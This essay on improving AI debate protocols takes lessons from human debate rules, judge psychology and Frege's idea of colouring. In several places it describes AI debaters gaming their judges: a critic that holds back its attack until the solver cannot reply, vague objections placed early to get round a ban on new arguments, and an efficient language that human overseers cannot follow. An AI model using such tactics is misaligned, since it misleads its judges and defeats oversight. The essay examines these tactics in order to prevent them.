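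*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 online post by a former policy debater, reports that many speakers read at about 300 words a minute. It calls this practice, known as spreading, "a normalised human form of gaming these rules". Once everyone does it, speed may not help anyone win, but a debater who slows down alone still risks leaving arguments unanswered.

Spreading is almost the opposite of eloquence, so a neutral rewriter would preserve all 78 arguments. A word limit would remove the advantage of speaking fast, but debaters would still be rewarded for packing in arguments. AI debaters with a limited number of tokens might develop a more efficient, "inhuman" language, a possibility raised in the post. A model judge might follow such a language even when the people supervising it could not.

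### Rules about evidence

The National Speech & Debate Association's rules go further than the quotation checkers in AI debate experiments:

| Violation | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| Adding or deleting words so that the author's conclusion changes | Loss of the round and disqualification |
| Failing to produce the source of a quotation or paraphrase on request | Loss of the round and disqualification, unless the debater produces it soon afterwards |
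| Claiming to have read out a whole marked passage while skipping parts of it | Loss of the round |
| Attributing to an author a view that the author mentions only to criticise | Loss of the round |
| Replacing words inside a quotation with an ellipsis | Loss of the round |

A program that looks for matching words would miss a view that the author mentions only to criticise, because the quotation itself is genuine.

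A debater can formally accuse an opponent of distorting, inventing or skipping evidence. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence. If the accusation is right, the accused side loses, and if it is wrong, the accuser loses. Debaters can avoid this risk by criticising evidence without making a formal accusation.

A similar rule might discourage AI critics from inventing faults, but it would discourage some critics more than others. If the judge always rules correctly, a formal accusation improves a debater's chances only when

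p > w,

where p is the probability that the accusation is right and w is the debater's chance of winning without it. A debater with a 60% chance of winning should accuse only if at least 60% sure. One with a 5% chance gains from an accusation that is probably false. A developer could deal with this by making a false accusation cost more than an ordinary loss.

### Lincoln–Douglas and Public Forum

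American schools added two other formats, partly to get away from the speed and technicality of policy debate. The first, Lincoln–Douglas, has one debater on each side and a topic that calls for a value judgement, such as whether one principle should outweigh another. Public Forum has teams of two, speeches of at most four minutes, and "crossfire" periods in which debaters from both sides question each other. It also bans detailed plans for carrying out a proposal, so debaters have to argue about the general position.

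Changing the topic did not keep Lincoln–Douglas from becoming like policy debate. Ethan Elasky, a former Lincoln–Douglas debater who now studies AI debate, replied to the 2026 post that both formats "have degenerated to argumentative games". Elasky said the only rules left are the speech times, the names of the two sides and a topic announced in advance, which debaters often ignore. Elasky also used college policy rounds for practice, which suggests how similar the formats had become. Lincoln–Douglas has some of the time pressure that encourages speed in policy debate, because the affirmative debater has four minutes to answer a seven-minute speech.

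The final of the 2025 National Debate Tournament, a college policy championship, shows how far a debate can move from its topic. Kansas argued for taxing the carbon emissions caused by the lifestyles of the richest Americans. Binghamton rejected Kansas's whole approach to debating, which relied on empirical evidence and policy analysis. *NDT Alumni News for 2025* (2025) reports that Binghamton argued this approach ignored the marginalisation of Black people in debate and society, and asked the judges to impose a "luxury tax" on the Kansas debate programme instead. Binghamton won by three votes to two.

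Whether this was an exploit depends on what the debate is for. Someone who thinks debating should also examine its own practices could think the verdict was sound. But a developer who needs to know whether a program has a bug cannot let the debaters change the question.

There is less evidence about changes in Public Forum. Elasky names policy and Lincoln–Douglas as the formats under the most pressure to optimise, which suggests that Public Forum has changed less. Its shorter speeches leave little time for long quotations, so debaters have a reason to paraphrase. The association's rules require a paraphrase to be as accurate as a quotation, and the debater must be able to show the exact lines it came from.

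Some recent competitions try to bring back ordinary speech by awarding points for it. The Reagan Foundation's *Ronald Reagan Debate Series Ballot* (2025) tells debaters to appeal to the average American voter, speak at a reasonable pace, and avoid jargon and debate theory. Its highest mark for personality goes to debaters who excel at "incorporating the attributes of Reagan's speaking style". These criteria discourage spreading (very fast delivery) by rewarding a different style, which debaters can also learn to perform.

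### Scoring style in World Schools debates

World Schools is an international format for secondary school students. Judges mark each main speech out of 100, with 40 marks for content, 40 for style and 20 for strategy, which covers structure and the choice of issues. The World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025) defines content as the argument "divorced from the speaking style".

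In practice, judges must give each speaker between 24 and 32 marks for content and the same range for style, so differences in style can matter as much as differences in content. Suppose one speaker gets 30 for content and 26 for style, while another gets 27 for content and 30 for style. If both get 14 for strategy, the second speaker wins by 71 to 70 despite having weaker content.

Scoring style openly at least shows how much of the difference in scores came from it. An AI developer could collect separate marks for style and content and use only the content mark, although a judge who enjoyed a speech might also overrate its arguments.

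Unlike policy debate, World Schools also requires judges to mark down a weak argument even if the other team never exposes it, so teams gain less from making many bad arguments. But this relies on judges recognising weak arguments, and the rules tell them not to use specialised knowledge. In an AI debate on a technical subject, a weak judge might have to either accept any unanswered argument or guess which ones are bad.

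The rules also penalise needless and inaccurate attacks on the other side. For example, speakers should lose marks for falsely claiming that their opponents gave no reasons. If they do this to avoid answering an important argument, they should lose marks for content and strategy as well as style. A judge can enforce this without knowing the subject, because the opponents' reasons are in their speeches.

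### Judging as an ordinary intelligent voter

In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), four teams of two give eight seven-minute speeches. Teams learn the topic only 15 minutes before the debate begins and cannot look things up online while they prepare, so they cannot bring evidence gathered specifically for it.

WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) tells judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter". This voter follows the news and can understand complex arguments, but has no specialist knowledge and no settled view on the topic. Organisers first compiled the manual for the 2015 championships. WUDC overhauled it in 2021 and updated it for 2026, so some details may have changed since the 2023 edition.

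The imaginary voter is smarter than many real voters. Under the manual, judges should not reward "irrational rabble-rousing" even if an ordinary voter would have fallen for it. A model judge trained to predict human verdicts would reward it, because predicting verdicts accurately means reproducing people's mistakes. An instruction to judge like a careful person would set a better standard, but experiments with instructions to ignore style suggest that a model might not follow it.

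Unlike World Schools, British Parliamentary debating has no separate criterion for style. According to the manual, powerful delivery adds nothing to a sentence that doesn't give a reason, but judges must be able to understand a reason to be persuaded by it. Speaking too fast to follow is therefore self-defeating, and technical terms such as "Laffer curve" count for little unless the speaker explains them. The number of arguments does not matter in itself.

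But the manual allows debaters to keep some emotion. It prefers the statement that a policy will push some of the poorest people into life-threatening poverty to "a rise in subsistence level deprivation amongst lower decile groups", because the first version, which is plainer and more emotional, conveys what is at stake. A neutral rewriter might well replace the first version with the second.

These instructions have not stopped debaters from exploiting judges. David Africa, a former champion who competed in British Parliamentary and similar formats, wrote in reply to the 2026 post that debaters speak very quickly and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. Claiming that there are three structural reasons for something sounds like analysis even if none of the reasons is good. Africa reports seeing something similar in experiments with AI debate.

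### Saving the best argument for last

The 2026 post was a response to research by Wells and colleagues in which a critic learned to hold back its attack until the solver could no longer reply. Policy debate already has rules against this. Speakers cannot introduce new arguments in the last four speeches, and the affirmative team, which must prove its case, speaks last. The former policy debater who wrote the post suggested testing this structure against simpler protocols, along with cross-examination and separate models for each speaking role.

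Africa and Elasky were both sceptical of taking rules from human debate, which they thought was more useful as a guide to how AI debate might fail. Africa pointed out that debate training often uses self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. Extra roles and rules would make the two sides less alike, which could weaken self-play and make the protocol harder to analyse. Africa also warned that training models to act like aggressive debaters might teach them bad habits that carry over to other work.

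Elasky's main objection came from complexity theory. A human team has to present its whole case in its opening speeches, whereas theoretical work on AI debate treats an argument as a huge tree of claims and has the debaters explore only one branch. Requiring a complete case at the start limits debate to problems in the class MA, roughly those for which a judge could check a full written proof in a reasonable time using some random choices. Debate over a tree of claims can in theory reach PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger.

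Even so, Elasky proposed a version of the ban for debates in ordinary text. Each side would first set out its full position. A debater could then make a new argument only in direct response to something new from the other side, and developers would prompt or train the judge to ignore any other new arguments. Having both sides speak at the same time would also reduce the advantage of going last, but without the ban, debaters could still save their best arguments for the final round.

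The exception for new developments lets an honest critic point out a faulty assumption that the solver first reveals in its rebuttal. A strict ban on new arguments would prevent this. World Schools has a narrower exception, which lets speakers illustrate an existing argument with a new example in their closing speeches.

Even a weak judge can often enforce a ban on new arguments by comparing the last speech with earlier ones. A trained critic might get around the ban by writing "step 4 is doubtful" at the start and explaining the supposed error only at the end. The judge would therefore have to require the first objection to be detailed enough for the solver to answer, and a tight word limit could make that difficult.

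The former policy debater conceded that the plans people defend in policy debate are "ridiculous", but saw such failures as a reason to refine the rules instead of returning to simpler ones. The history of these formats partly supports both views. Debaters have exploited every major change, but a ban on late arguments targets the specific behaviour that Wells and colleagues observed and would take few resources to test.

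### How people and models rate debate speeches

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held 100 written debates between the language model Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of the 21 debaters for average performance.

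Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and equal to them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Yet the model did not win clearly more than half of the debates, which suggests that its smoother style helped little. With only 100 debates, though, a moderate advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. In the separate experiments where AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, the AI also supplied far more facts.

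Model judges may react more strongly to a polished speech. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025), in *Debatable Intelligence*, had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches from 1 to 5. Fifteen people had already rated each speech. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches. Older automatic systems produced the rest, some by joining arguments that people had written.

The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to the automatically generated ones. Qwen 2.5 72B and people both gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average. For speeches by the early language model GPT-2, Qwen's average was about 1.5, almost two points lower than people's.

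The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five of the strong judge models they chose preferred these to the human experts' speeches, including models from other developers, whose preference could not be a bias towards their own writing. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether human judges would have agreed.

Layout could explain part of the preference for GPT-4.1's speeches. They had neat paragraphs, an introduction, three arguments and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. Sternlicht and colleagues acknowledge that style may have raised the scores. Editing the transcripts into the same layout, without changing their arguments, would show how much of the gap remains.

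## What honest debaters lose when explanation is restricted

The clear layout of GPT-4.1's speeches may have impressed the judges, but it would also have helped them follow the arguments. Analogies, worked examples and stories can help in the same way. Rules against rhetoric often remove some of these aids from both sides. Losing them may hurt the debater who is right more, especially if the truth is unfamiliar and the wrong answer fits what the judge already believes.

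### The Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem is a puzzle based on an American game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and you choose door A. The host knows where the car is and must open a different door that does not hide it. The host opens door C. Should you switch to door B?

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant who first picked door A should switch to door B when the host offers the chance. But suppose a debate format allows only bare claims. The honest debater writes, "Switch. Door A has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and door B has a 2/3 chance." The dishonest debater writes, "Switching makes no difference. Two doors are left, so each has a 1/2 chance." Most people find the wrong answer obvious, so it hardly needs an explanation. The correct answer does need one, and without it a doubtful judge has no reason to change their mind.

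An illustration supplies the reason:

"You're more likely to win if you switch. Suppose there are 100 doors. You pick one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens 98 others that have goats behind them. Your first pick was probably wrong, so the car is probably behind the other closed door. The same reasoning applies to three doors."

Using 100 doors instead of three makes the effect of the host's knowledge much larger. If your first pick was right, the host could have left any one of the 99 other doors closed, so the chance of leaving the one you see closed was 1/99. If the car is behind that door, the host had to leave it closed. What you saw is therefore 99 times as likely if the car is there, compared with only twice as likely in the three-door version. A judge who cannot calculate either figure can still see that the host probably had a reason for skipping that door.

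The columnist Marilyn vos Savant used an example with a million doors to explain her answer to the Monty Hall problem in 1990. Today I Found Out's *The Story Behind the Most Heated, Controversial, and Downright Toxic Debate* (2024) reports that hundreds of readers still wrote in to disagree. According to Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem*, more than 1,000 people with PhDs told her magazine she was wrong. Kucharski suggests in *Can you convincingly explain the Monty Hall problem?* that explaining the answer may be harder than finding it.

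Experiments also suggest that extra doors help only some people. Saenen and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, reviewed studies in which people played versions with more doors. People switched more often than with three doors, and in one study they were more likely to give the right probabilities with 10 or 50 doors. But most still thought the last two doors were equally likely. These studies changed the puzzle, so they do not directly measure how well a hundred-door illustration explains the three-door version.

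### An equally appealing analogy for the wrong answer

The dishonest debater could reply with a different analogy. You and 99 others each buy a scratch card, and exactly one card wins. Ninety-eight of the others scratch their cards and lose, leaving only you and a stranger. Paying to swap cards with the stranger would be pointless, because each card now has an even chance of winning.

Everything in this story is true. It has the same numbers as the hundred-door version and is just as easy to picture. But the people scratching their cards did not know which one would win, whereas the host knows where the car is and avoids it. As Saenen and colleagues note, switching would give no advantage if the host could open the door with the car.

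A judge who already understands why the host's knowledge matters can tell which analogy fits, but other judges may choose the one that feels more natural, and the scratch cards support the answer most people start with. This is a strong argument for banning analogies, because the judges who need them most are the least able to recognise a bad one. In this debate, though, a ban would still leave the judge with the intuition that the chances are equal.

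### Worked examples

Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, tested whether a worked example could overcome that intuition. In one experiment, 50 people saw the Monty Hall problem without any training. Most (80%) knew how likely the host was to open door C if the car was behind door A and if it was behind door B, but did not conclude that door B was the better choice. None gave the right probabilities. A judge given only bare claims may likewise fail to see what follows from them.

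Another 50 people first learned to solve a similar puzzle about prisoners by imagining many repetitions and counting the results. Applied to Monty Hall, the method looks like this:

1. Imagine 30 games in which you choose door A, with the car behind each door in 10 of them.
2. If the car is behind door A, the host opens door C in 5 of the 10 games.
3. If the car is behind door B, the host opens door C in all 10 games.
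4. If the car is behind door C, the host never opens that door.
5. The host therefore opens door C in 15 games, and the car is behind door B in 10 of them.

Even after this training, only 32% gave the right probabilities. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because people were more likely to drop out of the longer version with training, and a few may have looked up the answer.

An explanation can also lead people to the right answer without teaching them why it is right. In a second experiment, Wilcox explained the ordinary puzzle and then changed it so that the host would open door C only 10% of the time if the car was behind door A. Counting the games in which the host opens door C the same way gives 1 with the car behind door A and 10 with it behind door B, so door B has a 10/11 chance.

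Of the people who had learned to count imagined games, 44% gave the correct figure for door B. Two popular explanations did no better than no explanation, with 4% correct. One lists the possible positions of the car. The other treats doors B and C as a group with a 2/3 chance, all of which passes to door B when the host opens door C. After these explanations, 68% and 72% of people repeated the old answer of 2/3. A debate judge who gave that answer would still have reached the right verdict if they only had to decide whether to switch.

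Worked examples also help outside this puzzle. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student who studied examples would score higher than about 68% of students who did not.

Debaters can choose misleading examples. Suppose one claims that n² + n + 41 is always a prime number and works through n = 1, 2 and 3, which give the primes 43, 47 and 53. The formula gives a prime for every whole number up to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The honest debater can refute the claim with this one example, so a ban on examples would remove the best reply as well as the misleading evidence.

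How much explanation a judge needs depends on what the judge already knows. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes earlier studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood it better from a more detailed text, while knowledgeable readers did better with a less detailed one. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports a similar result, that beginners learned more with extra support, from a review of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. A short, plain format may therefore suit experts better than it suits the weaker judges that debate is meant for. These studies tested people, and model judges may respond differently.

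### Stories and the order of evidence

A story connects events by time, cause and motive. According to the Open University's *Jury decision making*, the most popular psychological theory of how jurors decide is the story model, developed mainly by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. In this model, jurors turn the evidence into a story, filling gaps from their own knowledge, and then choose the verdict that best fits that story.

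In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) tested whether making a story easier to construct changes the verdict. They had 130 college students listen to a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences for each side. The prosecution's evidence always came first. Each side's sentences were either in story order, which followed the original events, or in witness order, which followed the testimony at the trial. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

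| Share choosing "guilty" | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%, although the evidence was the same in every condition. When the prosecution used story order, the rate was 15 or 28 percentage points higher, depending on the defence's order. When the defence used story order, the rate was 19 or 32 points lower, depending on the prosecution's order. Each condition had only about 33 students, so the exact figures are uncertain.

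An honest debater who can submit only scattered facts could therefore lose to a dishonest one who arranges the same kind of facts into a story. But when both sides used the same order, the conviction rates were similar, at 59% and 63%, so a rule that scrambled both cases equally would have changed the overall rate little. The experiment cannot show which order made verdicts more accurate, because it did not compare them with a known truth. Students were most confident when both sides used story order, which Pennington and Hastie had not predicted.

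Stories can also make people remember evidence they never received. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people were more likely to "recognise" a sentence if it belonged to the story behind their verdict, even if it had not been in the evidence. A dishonest debater might exploit this by leaving a gap for the judge to fill, and a checker would find no false claim there because the debater would not have made one.

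A detailed story also gives an opponent more to attack. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington say that a convincing story accounts for the evidence, contains no contradictions, fits what people know about the world, and has no important parts missing. Confidence in it also depends on whether another story explains the evidence equally well. At Simpson's murder trial, the prosecution committed early to a detailed account of the investigation, and the defence exploited small inconsistencies between the investigators' descriptions. The defence's own opening statement stayed vague about some events, partly to avoid such commitments. Requiring a full account could expose a liar's inconsistencies, but it would make an honest debater with untidy evidence vulnerable too.

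Other stories at the trial contained no evidence. In a closing argument, the prosecutor Christopher Darden asked jurors to imagine a baby screaming in a burning house. The baby was "Baby Justice", and the defence lawyers were standing in the smoke. A rule that every event in a story must have supporting evidence would exclude this story but still allow a chronological account of the crime.

Such a rule would preserve much of what makes stories useful, assuming that story form helps. *Memory and comprehension of narrative versus expository texts* (Mar, Li and colleagues, 2021) combined experiments with more than 33,000 people and found that stories were easier to understand than essays, by 0.48 standard deviations. But there were signs that studies favouring stories were more likely to be published. Few studies matched the content of the stories and essays, and the results of those that did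 were too uncertain to show that retelling the same facts as a story helps.

### Signposting

Signposts such as headings, numbered points and words like "because" and "therefore" show how the parts of an argument fit together. Mar and colleagues suggest that essays may be harder to understand partly because they rarely contain enough connecting words, although their analysis did not test this.

Some signposts, such as "because", are also claims. "The host avoids the car. Door B is more likely" contains two statements. "Because the host avoids the car, door B is more likely" adds the claim that the first supports the second, which an opponent can challenge. A rewriter who split the argument into separate facts would remove this step of reasoning.

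Signposting can also make a weak argument look complete, as when debaters announce three "structural reasons" without giving a good one. But connecting words take up little space, and the judge can check whether the debater goes on to give three reasons, so signposting is a poor candidate for a complete ban.

### What each format takes away

| Format | Analogies and worked examples | Story order | Signposts |
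|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewriting | A rewriter may mistake them for decoration | Survives unless the rewriter regroups the claims | Mostly survive |
| Quotations only | Available only if the source contains them | Debater can arrange the quotations | Mostly lost |
| Arguments of up to 250 characters | Only very short ones fit | Broken up across rounds | Numbering and a few connecting words |
| Critiques of up to 150 words | Short ones fit | Only a brief account fits | Survive |
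| Style control | Remain, but may lower the corrected score by adding length | Remains | Remain, but headings and lists may lower the score |
| Judges told to ignore style | Remain, though a judge may discount them | Remains | Remain, though a judge may discount them |

The hundred-door argument fits within 250 characters, so a length limit does not rule out every useful analogy. The count of 30 games is too long for that limit but would fit within 150 words. Explaining a subject that involves several new concepts would take much more space. OpenAI's team found that very short claims can also be ambiguous. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that even a 150-word limit kept critics from explaining subtle errors. An honest debater loses most under a quotation-only format when the judge cannot understand the source, as in the dispute over the long proof.

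### When a ban helps

A ban on analogies will usually stop some good arguments and some bad ones. To compare the losses, suppose the judge can decline to give a verdict. Let H be the honest side's chance of winning and D the dishonest side's chance. The ban increases the honest side's lead, H − D, only if

D₀ − D₁ > H₀ − H₁,

where 0 means before the ban and 1 means after it. In other words, the dishonest side's chance of winning must fall by more than the honest side's. If the judge always has to pick a winner, one side's loss is the other's gain, so the ban helps only if the honest side wins more often.

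With invented figures, the same rule could have opposite effects in two subjects:

| Subject | Analogies | Honest side wins | Dishonest side wins | No verdict | Honest lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability puzzles | Allowed | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30 points |
| Probability puzzles | Banned | 35% | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| Meaning of a lease | Allowed | 60% | 30% | 10% | 30 points |
| Meaning of a lease | Banned | 55% | 10% | 35% | 45 points |

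In the puzzles, the honest side loses 25 points under the ban and the dishonest side loses only 5. In the lease disputes, the honest debater can usually quote the decisive clause and needs few analogies, so the honest side loses 5 points and the dishonest side loses 20.

The comparison also depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If that harm is k times the good a right verdict does, the ban helps when k × (D₀ − D₁) is greater than H₀ − H₁. For the puzzles, k would have to be more than 5. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might accept fewer right verdicts in return for fewer wrong ones, since no verdict would only mean further checks, but someone using debate to answer ordinary questions probably would not.

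No published experiment appears to have measured these losses for a ban on analogies in AI debate. Researchers could measure them using questions with known answers, but they would need to train separate debaters with and without the ban to capture how each side adapts to it.

### Letting the opponent attack an analogy

One compromise is to allow an analogy but give the opponent space to say where it fails. The honest debater could answer the scratch-card analogy in 20 words: "The people scratching tickets didn't know which one would win. The host knows where the car is and avoids it."

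Seeing similar cases together can help people notice such a difference. Saenen and colleagues describe an experiment that paired the usual Monty Hall problem with a version in which the host opens a door only if the contestant has chosen the car. In that version, the contestant should stay. People answered more accurately when they saw the two versions side by side than one after the other.

A bad analogy might teach the judge something once the opponent has explained the mistake. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that people learned more from flawed examples when they received or wrote an explanation of the error. But the learners did not have to judge between two people who disagreed about where the error was.

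The dishonest debater can also attack a good analogy, for example by saying that the game has only three doors, not a hundred. This is true, so the judge has to decide whether the difference matters. The rules could require the attacker to explain how it changes the answer. The honest debater could then reduce the number of doors step by step. If the host always leaves one other door closed, switching wins 99% of the time with 100 doors, 90% with 10, 75% with 4 and 67% with 3, so the advantage shrinks but switching is still better in the original game. The scratch-card analogy would fail a similar test, because its answer changes if someone who knows the winning card decides which cards to reveal.

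### Letting the judge ask for an explanation

Another compromise is for debaters to begin with short claims and let the judge ask for an analogy, an example or a definition. A confused judge could then get help without adding to the reading for judges who understand the subject. Khan and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from letting people question the debaters, but their debates were about stories, which required few unfamiliar concepts.

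This approach can fail because judges may not know when they need help. In Wilcox's first experiment, untrained people rated their understanding at 3.18 out of 5, although none had the right probabilities. The trained group, nearly a third of whom were right, rated theirs at 2.42. A judge who feels sure that the chances are equal has no reason to ask a question.

Debaters could therefore be allowed to offer one explanation unasked. Alternatively, the judge could be required to answer a short test question before giving a verdict, and each side would explain if the answer was wrong. Tubau and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)*, argue that people need explicit instruction to overcome the intuition that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, so a test alone would probably not be enough.

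A developer could give judges a prepared lesson before the debate starts, so that debaters wouldn't have to teach them. Wilcox's participants learned from such a lesson, which used a different puzzle. Prepared lessons would work for established subjects such as probability, but for a new scientific claim, the debaters might be the only systems able to write one.

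## Whether content can be separated from presentation

Removing rhetoric from an argument requires separating its content from its presentation, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. A ban on analogies, for example, removes reasons as well as rhetoric, because an analogy is partly an argument.

### Frege's argument that separation is possible

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave a clear argument for such a line. *Begriffsschrift* (Frege, 1879), which introduced a notation for logic, compares "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" with "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea". Frege held that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual content if, for any further premises P and any conclusion q,

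q follows from A and P exactly when q follows from B and P.

The two sentences about Plataea meet this condition, so Frege's notation does not distinguish them. If two versions of a debate speech also met it, they would support the same conclusions. Any difference between the verdicts on them would have to come from the wording's effect on the reader, and a neutral rewriter could remove that effect without removing any of the reasons.

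In a summary of his views from 1906, which appears in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege called the part of a sentence that one can accept as true or reject as false the "thought". He called everything else "colouring". The words "and" and "but" differ only in colouring. In the dispute about the lease, a debater could write either of these sentences:

- "The flat is on the third floor, and the tenant may keep a dog."
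- "The flat is on the third floor, but the tenant may keep a dog."

"Tom lives on the third floor and has a dog" and "Tom lives on the third floor but has a dog" are true in exactly the same circumstances. A debater who writes "but" also hints that living on the third floor might have ruled out a dog. Frege, in *Der Gedanke* (1918), says that such hints make no difference to the thought a sentence expresses. For example, "Alfred has not come yet" hints that someone expects Alfred, but it is not false if nobody does.

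The hint could still help a judge who has not read the lease, by prompting the judge to ask why the floor matters. Frege's readers disagree about whether colouring can inform anyone in this way. The philosopher Michael Dummett took colouring to consist of the mental images that a word calls up, which a judge would do well to ignore. Sander (2019), in *Two misconstruals of Frege's theory of colouring*, replies that this reading relies on Frege's remarks about poetry. Sander argues that convention fixes what people hint at with "but", so listeners can understand the hint even though the speaker does not assert it and it does not affect what follows logically.

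### Five hard cases

Hedges and stated confidence are the most important hard case for debate. Frege's notation has no sign for "necessary", because a speaker who uses the word only hints at the grounds for a judgement. This omission is harmless in mathematics, where the proof shows the grounds. A debate judge often cannot check the grounds, and the debater's confidence may be the only clue to them. "Clause 15 probably applies" also supports different decisions from "Clause 15 applies", since a tenant might risk buying a dog only if told the second. A judge should therefore take account of a hedge, especially one that weakens the debater's own case. Expressions of certainty deserve little weight unless the debater loses something by being wrong, as under the OpenAI team's scoring rule.

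The order of points should usually make no difference, because two independent reasons have the same combined force whichever comes first. In practice, the experiments with trial evidence showed that order can affect verdicts. But order can also suggest a claim. For example, "The tenant bought a dog and signed the lease" suggests that the tenant bought the dog before signing, which might matter in court.

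Frege's 1892 essay *Sense and Reference* discusses a more difficult example, a sentence in which Napoleon, "who recognized the danger to his right flank", personally leads his guards in an attack. Most readers will assume that the danger was Napoleon's reason. Frege thinks the sentence would probably not be false if Napoleon had made the decision before noticing the danger. By this standard, the suggested reason is not part of the thought the sentence expresses. In a debate about Napoleon's motives, however, that reason would be the main point at issue, and a careful judge should not accept it merely because of how the debater arranged the sentence.

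Emphasis can change what a sentence claims. "Clause 15 only lets tenants keep *dogs*" rules out cats, while "Clause 15 only lets *tenants* keep dogs" rules out a lodger's dog. A rewriter who deletes the italics makes the two sentences identical. The judge should use emphasis to work out what the debater is claiming, but not as evidence that the claim is true.

Frege's distinction between thought and colouring applies to sentences, so it does not cover what a debater leaves out. Yet an omission can be strong evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the lease contains a clause favouring the tenant, and that the tenant's debater would quote such a clause 90% of the time if it existed. If the debater does not quote one, the chance that it exists falls to 9%. Short formats make omissions harder to interpret, because under a tight word limit the debater might quote the clause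 only 30% of the time, and the same omission would then lower the chance only to 41%.

Loaded words such as "regime" resemble Frege's example of "cur", an insulting word for a dog. Frege thought that "This cur howled the whole night" expresses the same thought as the sentence with "dog". A debater who writes "regime" instead of "government" expresses disapproval, but a debater assigned to attack the government would do that anyway, so the word should change the judge's opinion very little. It would be more informative in a quotation from someone who normally supports the government.

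Replacing a loaded word can change a sentence's meaning. Sander points out that believing dogs are adorable seems different from believing curs are adorable. A rewriter should therefore keep loaded words in reports of what other people said or believe.

### What "90% survive" tells a listener

A debater can say that 90% of patients survive a treatment or that 10% die. Each statement implies the other, so they are equivalent under Frege's condition. But people are more willing to accept a treatment when they read the survival rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect, and many have considered it irrational.

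Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that such a reaction can be rational. They call two descriptions information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their later book chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, explains why logical equivalence alone is not enough. "90% survive" and "10% die" have the same logical implications, but the listener also knows which one the speaker chose and can draw further conclusions from that choice.

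In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white sides, while others had one with five black sides and one white side. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

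Listeners respond to this habit. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full, apparently because they took "half-empty" to mean that the cup used to contain more.

A speaker's opinion can also affect the choice of wording. In another experiment, people read about either an excellent research team or an incompetent one. Both teams had the same proportion of successful projects, but people who read about the excellent team were much more likely to describe their team by its success rate.

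This doesn't prove that every framing effect is a sensible inference. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the competing explanation that a phrase like "75% lean" simply has more pleasant associations than "25% fat". Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, considers whether the information about what is normal might be part of the sentence's meaning. If it is, even a strict account of content would have to include it.

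### When the choice of words stays informative

Suppose a speaker says "90% survive" rather than "10% die" with probability a if the treatment's survival rate is higher than usual for the disease, and with probability b if it isn't. A listener who hears "90% survive" should multiply the odds that the rate is higher than usual by a/b. If people described treatments the way they described dice, a would be 0.83 and b would be 0.36. A listener who started at 50% would then move to 70% after hearing "90% survive" and to 21% after hearing "10% die".

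Now suppose that a fraction s of speakers want to promote the treatment and always mention survival. After "90% survive", the odds of C change by a factor of

[s + (1 − s)a] / [s + (1 − s)b].

| Speakers who always mention survival | Chance of C after "90% survive" | Chance of C after "10% die" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 21% |
| Half | 57% | 21% |
| Nine in ten | 51% | 21% |
| All | 50% | Nobody says this |

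As promoters become more common, the favourable wording becomes almost useless as evidence, while the unfavourable wording remains useful because only sincere speakers use it. This lasts at least until promoters learn that an occasional admission makes them look honest.

A debater assigned to defend the treatment is a promoter. Sher and McKenzie asked some people to persuade a listener to choose a public health programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives, and others to argue for a gamble with the same expected result. Those promoting the certain option were more likely to describe the programmes in terms of lives saved. Sher and McKenzie warn that the task was artificial.

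A neutral rewriter who replaces "90% survive" with "90% survive and 10% die" therefore destroys evidence, but in a debate that evidence is usually weak. The loss is greater if the rewriter also neutralises quotations. A doctor who described the treatment years before the debate had no reason to please this judge, so the doctor's wording may still show what was normal at the time, although the debater chose which doctor to quote.

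Developers could also ask a model to describe the evidence before telling it which side to defend. That description would be less strategic, unless training had taught the model to expect a debate. More simply, the debater could state that the usual survival rate is 80%. The judge would then have the information that the wording could only imply, and the opponent could dispute the figure.

### Arguments for an audience

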